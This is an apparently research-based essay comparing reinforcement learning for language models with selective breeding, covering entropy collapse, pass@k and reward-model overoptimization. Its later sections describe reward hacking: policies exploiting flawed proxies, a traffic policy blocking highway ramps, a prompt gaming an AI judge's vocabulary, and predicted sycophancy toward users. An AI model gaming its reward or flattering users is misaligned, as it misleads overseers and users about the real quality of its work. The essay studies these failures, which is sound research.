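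GRPO also slows the decline by dividing the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. In large groups, this makes the size of the update proportional to √(p(1 − p)) rather than p(1 − p). As the pass rate rises from 50% to 99%, the update shrinks to a fifth of its size instead of a twenty-fifth. This makes GRPO more like ordinary breeding, where keeping the best fifth produces a response proportional to the standard deviation. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the division amounts to training on a rescaled pass rate, so the ideal policy is still one that always passes. The division can't help when every answer in a group gets the same reward.

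### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

Low reward variance can slow training even if the reward ranks every answer correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a lower limit on the time training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount. This minimum time is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes it ten times as long. The limit applies to the true score as well as the proxy.

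They tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model to stand in for human preferences. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of answers. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing the true scores together without changing their order. On a common scale, the squeezed reward had a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five proxies.

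The squeezed reward raised the true score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy even worked better than training directly on the true score. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the true score. An average of variance and accuracy correlated better with the gain in the true score, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, including the deliberately squeezed one. With longer training, proxies stopped improving the true score sooner and sometimes lowered it.

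Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one language model was not the best for another, because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one model's likely answers but nearly equal scores to another's. Breeders have a similar problem when a trait is heritable in one herd but hardly varies in another.

But scores that are close together would not slow a breeder down. A farmer who keeps the heaviest fifth of the birds picks the same ones whether their weights differ by 500 grams or 5, as long as the scale ranks them correctly. Best-of-n also depends only on the ranking, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for it. Their result about close scores therefore concerns gradient training, and we can't assume that it applies to breeding.

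### Where training differs from breeding

The equations describe how selection changes averages. They leave out where variation comes from, how a population can lose it permanently, and what happens to individuals that fail the true goal. Training differs from breeding in all three, and some of these differences make training safer while others make it more dangerous.

Small herds permanently lose gene versions by chance. A policy has no herd size, and the last step of a language model's calculation never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, so permanent loss is less likely in principle. But an answer with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear in a group of eight sampled answers, and training can't reward it unless it does.

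Developers can also undo losses by reloading a saved copy of the model, called a checkpoint. This makes the warning about exhaustion matter much less for them, because they can reload in minutes what a breeder needs generations to rebuild. Checkpoints help less against a bad proxy, because the developer must first notice the damage.

Inbreeding depression has no direct counterpart in AI training. A model has no second copy of its weights that could mask a fault, and training does not cross it with a relative. The evidence from Holsteins is therefore not a reason to worry about narrow training data, though developers may have other reasons.

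New variation is easier to produce in training than in breeding. A language model builds answers from many small choices, so it can combine familiar steps into an answer that nobody has seen, and developers can make its choices more random. According to *Progress and open problems in evolutionary dynamics* (2018), long-term adaptation depends on new mutations among the few fittest individuals. In *Limiting fitness distributions in evolutionary dynamics* (2015), fitness can rise at a constant speed when mutations are very frequent and have tiny effects, but it follows a power of time when a population can draw only on existing variation. By this reasoning, a model in training should be able to keep improving for longer than a closed herd. But its new answers can include new ways to exploit a flawed proxy, so the added variation can also make that problem worse.

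Unlike a chicken, a model can also represent its grader. A language model has learned from large amounts of text how people judge answers and what they overlook, and training can strengthen any use of this knowledge that raises the score. Training is then likely to produce answers that score highly because of flaws in the reward, which is the kind of relation between proxy and goal that produced the reversal in the table. This difference makes overoptimization more likely in training than in breeding.

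The last difference also makes overoptimization more likely. A sterile hen leaves no chicks, however heavy she is, so natural selection limits how far a breeder can increase weight at the expense of fertility. In Yoo's fruit flies, natural selection reversed much of the gain. No similar limit applies to a policy that gives useless answers with high scores, so training will keep reinforcing those answers until a person changes the reward or stops the run.

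The KL penalty resembles natural selection in that it holds the policy near its starting point and would pull it back if the developer made it stronger. But the penalty acts on useful and harmful changes alike, whereas natural selection opposes the breeder specifically where the animals are becoming less able to survive or reproduce.

### What breeding still predicts

Three predictions still apply despite these differences. The first is that returns diminish as reward variance falls. A flattening graph of reward against KL divergence is not enough to confirm this, because the graph flattens even when the variance stays constant. A better test is whether progress resumes when the developer introduces harder prompts or finer scoring. If progress stops while rewards still vary widely, the cause must be something other than a lack of variance, as it was for the mice whose running distance stopped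 increasing while they still had genetic variance. Falling entropy does not necessarily mean that reward variance is falling, because a policy can lose variety that the reward never measured.

The second prediction is that the proxy is less closely related to the true goal among highly scored outputs than among outputs in general. Some weakening is harmless, because outputs chosen for similar scores differ little in what the proxy measures. The true score falls only if its covariance with the proxy becomes negative. Developers can look for this by having people judge the outputs that the reward model scores highest, and repeating the test as the policy changes.

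The covariance rule from breeding also predicts that an ability nobody scores will decline if answers that show it tend to score lower, and improve if they tend to score higher. If raters prefer agreement, for instance, a model should become less willing to correct its users. Sterility can stop such a decline in breeding, but training has no equivalent limit.

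## Does reinforcement learning use up a model's variety?

If training behaves like strong selection, a model's answers should become more alike, which should then slow its progress. Researchers have confirmed many times since 2025 that the answers become more alike, but they disagree about whether this slows progress.

Most of their experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer instead of a reward model. For mathematical problems, this check stays much closer to the true goal than a learned reward does, so researchers can study the loss of variety separately from the failure of a proxy. Developers use the same algorithms with learned rewards, though the results may not carry over exactly.

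### How entropy collapses

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Researchers usually calculate the entropy of the next token at each point in an answer and average it over many answers, as *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes. This average is a good guide to variety in whole answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that the two rose and fell together during training.

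In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Without countermeasures, entropy fell steeply and then slowly approached zero, a pattern known as entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

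*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports this loss of variety in a model with 3 billion parameters trained on simple arithmetic word problems. Before training, a single token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of the positions in the model's answers. That share rose to 80% after 120 steps and 86% after 360. Most positions were therefore nearly fixed from the start, and training reduced the share where the model still had a real choice from 37% to 14%.

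The covariance rule explains why entropy usually falls. If training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and rescales, entropy changes at this rate per unit of β:

−Cov(log p, r)

Here p is an answer's current probability and r is its reward. Entropy falls when more probable answers tend to get higher rewards, and it rises when rare answers do.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the correct one scores one point more. If the correct answer starts at 80%, raising β by 1 takes it to 92%, and entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.42 bits. If it starts at 20%, the same change takes it to 40%, and entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.97 bits.

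Cui and colleagues measured the covariance in a model with 7 billion parameters. It was large early in training and smaller later, but it stayed positive, so entropy kept falling. The choices that were most probable at the start were mostly right, and training made them more probable.

Rewarded answers become more probable, so the next batch contains more of them and its answers differ less. The algorithm then has fewer differences to learn from, as in the groups where every answer passes. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, without entropy control, the training gradient can be no larger than twice the policy's entropy. The updates must therefore shrink as entropy approaches zero.

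### A curve with a ceiling

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted the relation between entropy and accuracy in all their experiments:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average token entropy in nats, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of training problems. Exp(H) is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so accuracy rises by a for each option that training removes. When entropy reaches zero, exp(H) is 1 and accuracy is b − a, the highest value the formula allows.

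A hypothetical model with a = 20 percentage points and b = 70 has an accuracy of about 34% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 48% at 0.1 nats. The ceiling is 50%, so once entropy has fallen to 0.1 nats, the model can gain only two more points, however long training continues.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to only the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The maize researchers' forecasts were far less successful. Three algorithms that calculate the training signal differently produced the same curve, so a and b seem to depend mainly on the model and its training problems.

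A close fit does not prove that lost entropy stops progress. Accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve would connect them even if both leveled off for another reason, such as a shortage of problems the model can still learn from. Cui and colleagues did discard prompts whose sampled answers all passed or all failed, so it is less likely that training stalled because the answers to each prompt gave no signal. They also acknowledge that other researchers have seen different patterns with different models or training data, and that the formula may not be universal.

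### One answer among several good ones

A policy can lose variety even when several answers earn the same reward. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, study a simple model with several good answers, each with a reward of 1, and one bad answer with a reward of 0. They prove that without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, training eventually puts all the probability on one of the good answers. The theorem covers both GRPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm.

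An example with two good answers, A and B, shows why. Each has a probability of 50% after the bad answer has almost disappeared. If the model happens to give A, REINFORCE makes A slightly more likely, say 52.5%. The model is now more likely to give A again, but another A would move the policy less than a B would move it back. These effects cancel, so the log-odds between the answers move at random, with an average change of zero. The steps become tiny when one answer is close to 100%, so a policy that gets there takes a very long time to leave.

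This arithmetic supports a slightly weaker claim than the theorem, because a policy that drifts at random could eventually drift back. The difference hardly matters in a training run of limited length. GRPO also makes no update when every sampled answer is correct, so the drift slows as wrong answers disappear.

This corresponds to a gene variant becoming fixed by chance in a small herd. Sampling more answers for each update slows the process, just as a larger herd slows fixation, because averaging over more answers makes each random step smaller.

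A KL penalty prevents the collapse. Dang and colleagues prove that under REINFORCE with this penalty, good answers keep their starting proportions relative to each other, so a solution that was twice as common as another stays twice as common. The penalty can therefore preserve the variety that already exists among good answers, but it cannot increase it.

Sampling also puts rare solutions at a disadvantage. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that the correct answers the base model already gives most often are the most likely to gain probability. Rarer ones often go unsampled. A correct answer with a probability of 8% has a 49% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight samples, while one with a probability of 2% has a 15% chance.

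A model's outputs can keep losing variety after its accuracy has peaked. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 points. Its paths kept getting less varied after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems. They gave every correct path a reward of 1 without subtracting the average reward, so correct paths kept changing the policy.

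### Entropy can change without learning

Part of the fall in entropy comes from clipping, a safety limit in the training algorithm. GRPO and similar methods often use one batch of answers for several updates. For each token, they divide its current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. They stop reinforcing the token once this ratio exceeds an upper limit, commonly 1.2, and stop suppressing it once the ratio falls below a lower limit, commonly 0.8. With an upper limit of 1.2, a batch can raise a token's probability from 80% to about 96%, but from 1% to only about 1.2%.

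Park and colleagues showed that the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. To separate these effects from learning, they trained models on random rewards unrelated to whether an answer was right. With the usual limits, entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. A model can therefore lose variety while learning nothing from its reward, just as a small herd loses genetic variation even without selection.

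Real rewards reduce entropy too. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under real ones. Jin and colleagues, however, found that raising the limit from 1.2 to 1.28 was enough to make entropy rise during training on real rewards.

If collapsing entropy is what stops progress, models that keep their entropy should do better. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. In ordinary training, accuracy on problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, levelled off early, after entropy collapsed. With the bonus, accuracy kept rising and ended higher. The model therefore improved without a lasting loss of entropy, contrary to the formula. The comparison also suggests that collapse can hold a model back.

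In other experiments, entropy and accuracy did not always change together. When Jin and colleagues trained the same model on about 600 problems instead of 17,000, entropy fell further, but accuracy was about the same. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on random rewards, and accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell. One model trained without clipping went from 65.6% to 76.6% on a set of mathematical problems within 100 steps, before its training became unstable and its accuracy dropped sharply. When the problems were too hard for a model, accuracy improved little as entropy fell, because the model could become more confident in wrong answers. Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that entropy and performance have no fixed causal relation.

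Jin and colleagues also found that training made their model's confidence a poorer guide to whether it was right, a problem that accuracy figures don't measure. Before training, the model gave clearly higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. After training, it gave higher probabilities to both, and the gap between them was narrower. The problem was worse in the runs where entropy fell furthest.

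### How much narrowing does accuracy require?

When a model stops giving wrong answers, its entropy usually falls, and that loss of variety is desirable. Researchers need to know how much of a loss was necessary for accuracy before they can call it harmful.

Board games make this possible, because a computer can list every best move. Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, used tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. If a position has n legal moves, k of which are equally good and best, a player who chooses a best move with probability p can have an entropy of at most

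h(p) + p log₂ k + (1 − p) log₂(n − k)

where h(p) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. The player reaches this maximum by spreading its choices evenly over the best moves and evenly over the others.

Suppose a position has six legal moves and two of them are best. A player who chooses at random has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A player who chooses a best move 90% of the time can have at most 1.57 bits, and a perfect player at most 1 bit. Perfect play therefore requires losing at least 1.58 bits. A player who always makes the same best move also loses the remaining bit, without playing any better.

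Sha and colleagues applied this test to an 8-billion-parameter model during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples and receives no reward. They sampled eight moves in each of 200 positions per game. When the examples showed one best move per position, entropy fell far below the maximum within the first few passes through the data, often long before the model played well. Estimates from eight samples are slightly low, by about 0.1 bits for two equally likely moves, but this error is too small to explain a fall to nearly zero.

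When the examples instead showed all the best moves, the model stayed closer to the maximum, but it was often less accurate unless it wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Reasoning itself usually narrowed the model's choices, lowering entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, and it clearly improved accuracy only in ordinary tic-tac-toe.

The study covers small games and mainly one model, and it doesn't test reinforcement learning. Imitating a single example per position is an obvious reason for a model to ignore equally good moves. A reward that accepts any best move would not have this flaw. Wang and colleagues' path-finding model shows that reinforcement learning can also narrow a policy more than accuracy requires, but nobody has measured that excess as precisely.

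How much variety is worth keeping also depends on the task. Gai and colleagues gave models extra reward for answers, both correct and incorrect, that the base model was unlikely to produce. This improved results on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that often has many solutions, but worsened results on a set of math problems with few distinct solutions. Rewarding likely answers had the opposite effects.

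### Does training add abilities or only sharpen them?

A model that answers correctly more often may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability ρ, then

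pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems half the time. Its average chance of solving a problem is 50% with one attempt (pass@1) and 99.6% with eight (pass@8). After training, it always solves the first problem but solves the second only 10% of the time. Its average pass@1 rises to 55%, but its pass@8 falls to 78%.

Real models show the same pattern. Dang and colleagues found that as supervised fine-tuning went on, a model tended to get each problem either almost always right or almost always wrong. Pass@1 improved, but pass@32 peaked early and then declined. Further reinforcement learning could also lower pass@k for large k.

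Some researchers hold that reinforcement learning mainly sharpens a model's existing abilities. They point to results like that of Gai and colleagues, who report that trained models sometimes do worse than their own base models when both have many attempts. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". Park and colleagues, however, cite several studies in which training produced abilities the base model lacked. One of them, *ProRL* by Liu and colleagues (2025), attributes this to prolonged training, with a looser upper clipping limit and a KL penalty to keep entropy up.

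Park and colleagues' results suggest that part of the decline in pass@k comes from the training settings. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with different clipping limits and tested it on four sets of math problems, three times for each setting.

| Clipping | Average accuracy of 32 answers (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits | 38.0 | 53.5 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 | 50.2 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 | 58.5 |

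The upper limit lowers entropy. Without it, the model solved more problems within 32 attempts (pass@32) and was just as accurate on average. In a test of 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, pass@32 was closely related to entropy, but average accuracy was not. These experiments show that training need not narrow a model so much. Because they compare trained models only with one another, they don't show that any of them learned to solve problems the base model could not.

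The relation also varies between tasks. Over the course of Jin and colleagues' training on mathematics, the correlation between entropy and pass@64 was 0.59 on one set of competition problems, 0.13 on another and −0.19 on programming problems. On the programming problems, average accuracy had a correlation of −0.89 with entropy, so the model became more accurate as it became less varied.

Pass@k can't settle the dispute by itself. It counts a lucky guess as a success if the final answer is right, and its result depends on how many attempts researchers can run. A solution with a one-in-a-thousand chance on each attempt has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 32 attempts, so a problem that looks impossible for the base model may only be very hard.

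Sharpening can also enable a model to do things it almost never did before. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model completes the proof 36% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. Selection likewise raised the oil content of the Illinois maize far above its original average, probably largely through gene versions that the maize already had.

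Exploration can also add variety. In the path-finding experiments, the model generates its own examples during training. Wang and colleagues argue that this lets it discover correct paths that were missing from its original data and learn from them, which a model that only imitates a fixed set of examples cannot do.

### Does one run's ceiling limit later models?

The ceiling b − a applies to a particular model trained on particular problems without entropy control, just as Robertson's limit applies to a single closed herd. Cui and colleagues found in their experiments that a and b changed smoothly with model size, and they expect larger models to have higher ceilings.

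Changing the training method can also improve results for the same base model. verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for a reinforcement learning library, compares several methods on a 32-billion-parameter model. Ordinary GRPO averaged 45.8% on seven sets of math problems. A method that restrains the updates that reduce entropy most averaged 52.2%, and it raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 21.8% to 36.8%. The model could therefore do better than its plateau under ordinary GRPO.

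Despite the ceilings in single runs, developers have kept releasing models that reason much better than those in the 2025 experiments. Each new generation usually combines a new base model with different data and training methods, much as a breeder might bring in new stock and change the selection programme at the same time. This success shows that developers can start again with a model that has more room to improve, though not that any single run could have continued indefinitely.

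## Does a learned reward stop tracking the true goal under heavy optimization?

A learned reward tracks the true goal less closely than a program that checks mathematical answers does. To learn whether its mistakes eventually outweigh the gains, researchers need to know the true score at every stage of optimization. Paying people to judge enough answers for this would be very expensive.

### A reward model in place of people

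Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human judges by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in pairs of answers to the same prompt, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized the answers of a GPT-3 language model against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

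The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the change in the true score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

α reflects how quickly the true score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly further optimization works against that improvement. With an α of 1 and a β of 0.2, best-of-n would achieve its largest gain, 1.25, at a d of 2.5, or about 6 nats. The gain would fall to zero by a d of 5, or 25 nats.

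Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. Their formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope there would be infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score declined less. More training data also helped, but reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n, as measured by KL divergence, before the true score peaked and then declined. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not raise the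 true score at any given distance from the starting policy, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the true score fall, so the proxies must have had another kind of error. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers unlike those in the proxies' training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even after extra length stops helping.

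A lower gold score does not necessarily mean that people would like the answers less. However, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, cite a 2020 study in which people rated a model's summaries as worse after it had overoptimized a learned reward. The gold-model design also leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what developers want. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

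### How much optimization a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of training data. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues at MIT looked for one, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They had a language model write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared the answers in pairs. They fitted the proxies to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

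For each proxy, the researchers tried many values of n in best-of-n and recorded the highest true score. This peak closely matched a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxies, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for a formula based on log M, 80.3% for one based on √M, and 57.1% for one based on M itself. The small advantage over log M was statistically significant for the two larger proxy sizes. The fit was slightly worse when the researchers added noise to the gold model's choices, which changed about a third of them.

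They explain the result by likening reward optimization to choosing the best of many random draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons. Comparing every pair among m answers takes about m²/2 comparisons, so M comparisons can rank about √(2M) answers. With 3,000 comparisons, a developer can rank about 77 answers, and the best will on average be 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000, the figures rise to about 775 answers and 3.2 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the gain by only about a third.

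Mistakes in single comparisons matter less as the set grows, because the developer can score each answer by the share of its comparisons that it wins. The KL divergence, K, sets a second limit. A policy that may move K nats from its starting point can pick the best of about e^K answers, so the gain grows as

√min(log M, K)

apart from a constant factor. In the example with 775 answers, about 6.7 nats are enough to use everything the comparisons reveal. Moving further brings no more true gain.

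In this theory, the true score levels off and does not fall. The proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's true score, given the comparisons, so the average true score of the chosen answers equals their average proxy score. Answers that appear in no comparison get the average score. A real reward model instead extrapolates scores for these answers, and an optimizer can select the ones it overestimates.

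The experiment does not settle whether the score levels off or falls after its peak, because Aouad and colleagues fitted their law only to the peak at each M. Instead of training a policy, they used best-of-n and a reweighting of the 8,192 stored answers, neither of which can move more than about 9 nats from the starting policy. The law can therefore be used to estimate how much true gain a given amount of feedback can support, but not how much a developer loses by optimizing past the peak.

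### Random mistakes

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied graders that pass or fail answers and sometimes make random mistakes. They summarise such a grader by one number, J, the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that decides by tossing a coin has a J of 0. If p is the policy's share of wrong answers, then in a simple model of GRPO it changes at the rate

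dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

where η sets the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Everything except J is positive, so J alone determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common.

Suppose a grader passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. J is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and the researchers estimate that training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect grader but reaches the same result. The last few errors take longer to eliminate than this estimate suggests. Doubling the length of an already long training run cuts the remaining share of wrong answers to a quarter with a perfect grader, but only to a half if the grader sometimes fails correct answers.

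The researchers tested the prediction by training a model with 3 billion parameters to write Python programs and deliberately introducing errors into its grades. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Random grading errors therefore slow progress without changing its direction, as errors in the chicken farmer's scale do.

This reassurance depends on the mistakes being random. Suppose the grader passes 80% of correct answers, 10% of ordinary wrong ones, and every wrong answer of one kind, which at first makes up 1% of all wrong answers. J starts at 0.69. As selection removes the ordinary wrong answers, this kind makes up a growing share of the wrong answers that remain. Once nearly all of them are of this kind, J is about −0.2 and the share of correct answers falls. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that J can change during training, and that their formula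 then gives only the direction of change at each moment.

### Rare but enormous mistakes

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors in a learned reward are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty may not stop a policy from reaching a high proxy score without doing any better on the true goal. Suppose the fraction of a policy's answers with an error above t is 1/t². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 2,000. If training makes the policy give such answers 1% of the time, its average proxy score rises by about 20 points, while its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.08 nats.

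The policy can do this while moving even less if it uses larger errors. If it gives answers with errors above a million once in every 100,000 tries, it also gains 20 points while moving only 0.00015 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would take 200 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also consider a developer who keeps only answers that score above a threshold, much as a breeder keeps only the heaviest birds. They prove that if the learned reward's errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavy tails, the average quality of the kept answers returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. Moderate selection can improve the answers before stricter selection undoes the improvement.

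They looked for extreme errors by searching for the text that one open reward model would score highest. The best text they found scored about two points above the language model's average answer, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that gave this text 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the starting policy and raise its average reward by only about 0.02 points. Other search methods might find larger errors. The researchers also point out that training may not find the policies in their proof, and that developers can rule out these policies by capping the reward.

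If optimization only favours higher proxy scores, errors that are independent of the answers can't push the average true score below where it started, however large they are, because a good answer is as likely as a bad one to get an error that raises its score. So if the average true score does fall below its starting value, either the errors depend on the answers or training is doing something other than favouring high scores.

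### Mistakes that optimization can exploit

In Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a model with only five possible answers shows the whole sequence exactly.

| Answer | Starting probability (%) | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy ranks a, b and c correctly but overrates d and e, which are rare at first. Wahi reweights the answers by e^(βr) and gives the true score at the start, the peak and the end. The other figures below are calculated from the same inputs.

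| β | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy score | Average true score | Correlation of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.62 | −0.65 |
| 20 | 2.66 | 0.92 | 0.40 | −0.99 |

The proxy's correlation with the true score starts at 0.93. The true score rises while the correlation is positive, peaks when the correlation reaches zero, and then falls. With best-of-n, the true score follows a similar course, peaking at about 0.68 and then falling towards 0.10, because a large enough sample almost always contains answer e.

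A second proxy in the same paper gives a score of 0.90 to answer a, which is worthless but makes up half of the policy's answers. This proxy's correlation with the true score is −0.43 at the start, so the true score falls immediately. An error in scoring common answers therefore does harm at once, whereas an error in scoring rare answers is hidden at first.

Distance from the starting policy does not reliably predict this danger. In another of Wahi's examples, the proxy overrates one of three equally likely answers. A policy 0.28 nats from the starting policy gives that answer 15% of the time, while one 0.013 nats away gives it 40%.

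The proxy score can also rise while the true score stays the same. Wahi reports a case from a production system in which an AI judge graded how well another AI explained its findings. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but it did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

### When does a falling score count as reward hacking?

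Researchers often call such failures reward hacking, but they have struggled to define the term. A policy trained on the opposite of the true reward will produce bad results, but nobody would say that it had exploited a reasonable proxy. A policy that makes only modest progress towards the true goal has not clearly exploited anything either.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both a proxy reward and reward hacking relative to the starting policy. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the starting policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy did. This definition is meant to capture the correlation breaking down under optimization, but the formal test compares only the policies' average true rewards, without measuring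 the correlation again.

By this definition, the reweighted policy in Wahi's first example overoptimizes without reward hacking, because its true score of 0.40 is still above the original 0.31. Best-of-n ends in reward hacking, with a true score of 0.10. The second proxy doesn't count as a proxy, because its correlation with the true score is negative from the start.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on flawed rewards in five settings, with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The table gives the true reward in each setting's own units. For the trained policies, each figure is the median of five runs.

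| Setting | What the proxy gets wrong | Starting policy | After training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Counts average speed, not commuting time | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic response | Leaves out political cost | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin ahead of health | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | Uses a small reward model in place of a larger one | 16.4 | 9.2 |
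| Watering tomatoes | Rewards making plants look watered | 5.9 | 2.4 |

In the traffic simulation, higher average speeds correlated with shorter journeys under normal driving. The policy learned to block the ramps onto a highway. This raised the average speed because cars already on the highway moved freely, but cars on the ramps could not move at all.

The true reward fell below its starting value in all five settings. If training only favoured higher proxy scores, independent noise cannot explain that drop. In the language-model test, the "true" reward was also a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it directly because they had found that a policy could exploit it too.

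They also prove how far a developer can rely on the starting correlation, r. If the proxy gain and the true gain are both in standard deviations under the starting policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

Here χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved, and it grows much faster than KL divergence when rare outputs become common. If proxy scores follow a bell curve and reweighting raises their average by one standard deviation, χ² is 1.72. A correlation of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.48, while a correlation of 0.5 guarantees none. After a proxy gain of two standard deviations, χ² is about 54, and only a correlation above 0.96 guarantees any true gain. The actual gain may be much larger than this worst case, but a high correlation under the starting policy is weak evidence of what happens far from that policy.

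### Does the correlation change for the same reasons as in livestock?

Several processes can change the genetic correlation between yield and fitness, and most have some counterpart in reward optimization. The simplest is a conflict that exists from the start, as with the cattle gene that adds muscle but makes births harder. Wahi's second proxy is the equivalent, and the harm begins immediately in both cases.

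The Bulmer effect and best-of-n selection both weaken correlations without reversing them. Suppose the proxy and true scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. If the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from every ten, the correlation among the chosen answers is about 0.77, even though their average true score is 1.4 standard deviations higher than before selection.

The five-answer model is closer to Falconer's explanation for why correlations turn negative, which is that selection first uses up the gene versions that improve both traits. In the model, answers that score badly on both measures disappear, which leaves the policy choosing among c, d and e. Among those three, a higher proxy score always means a lower true score.

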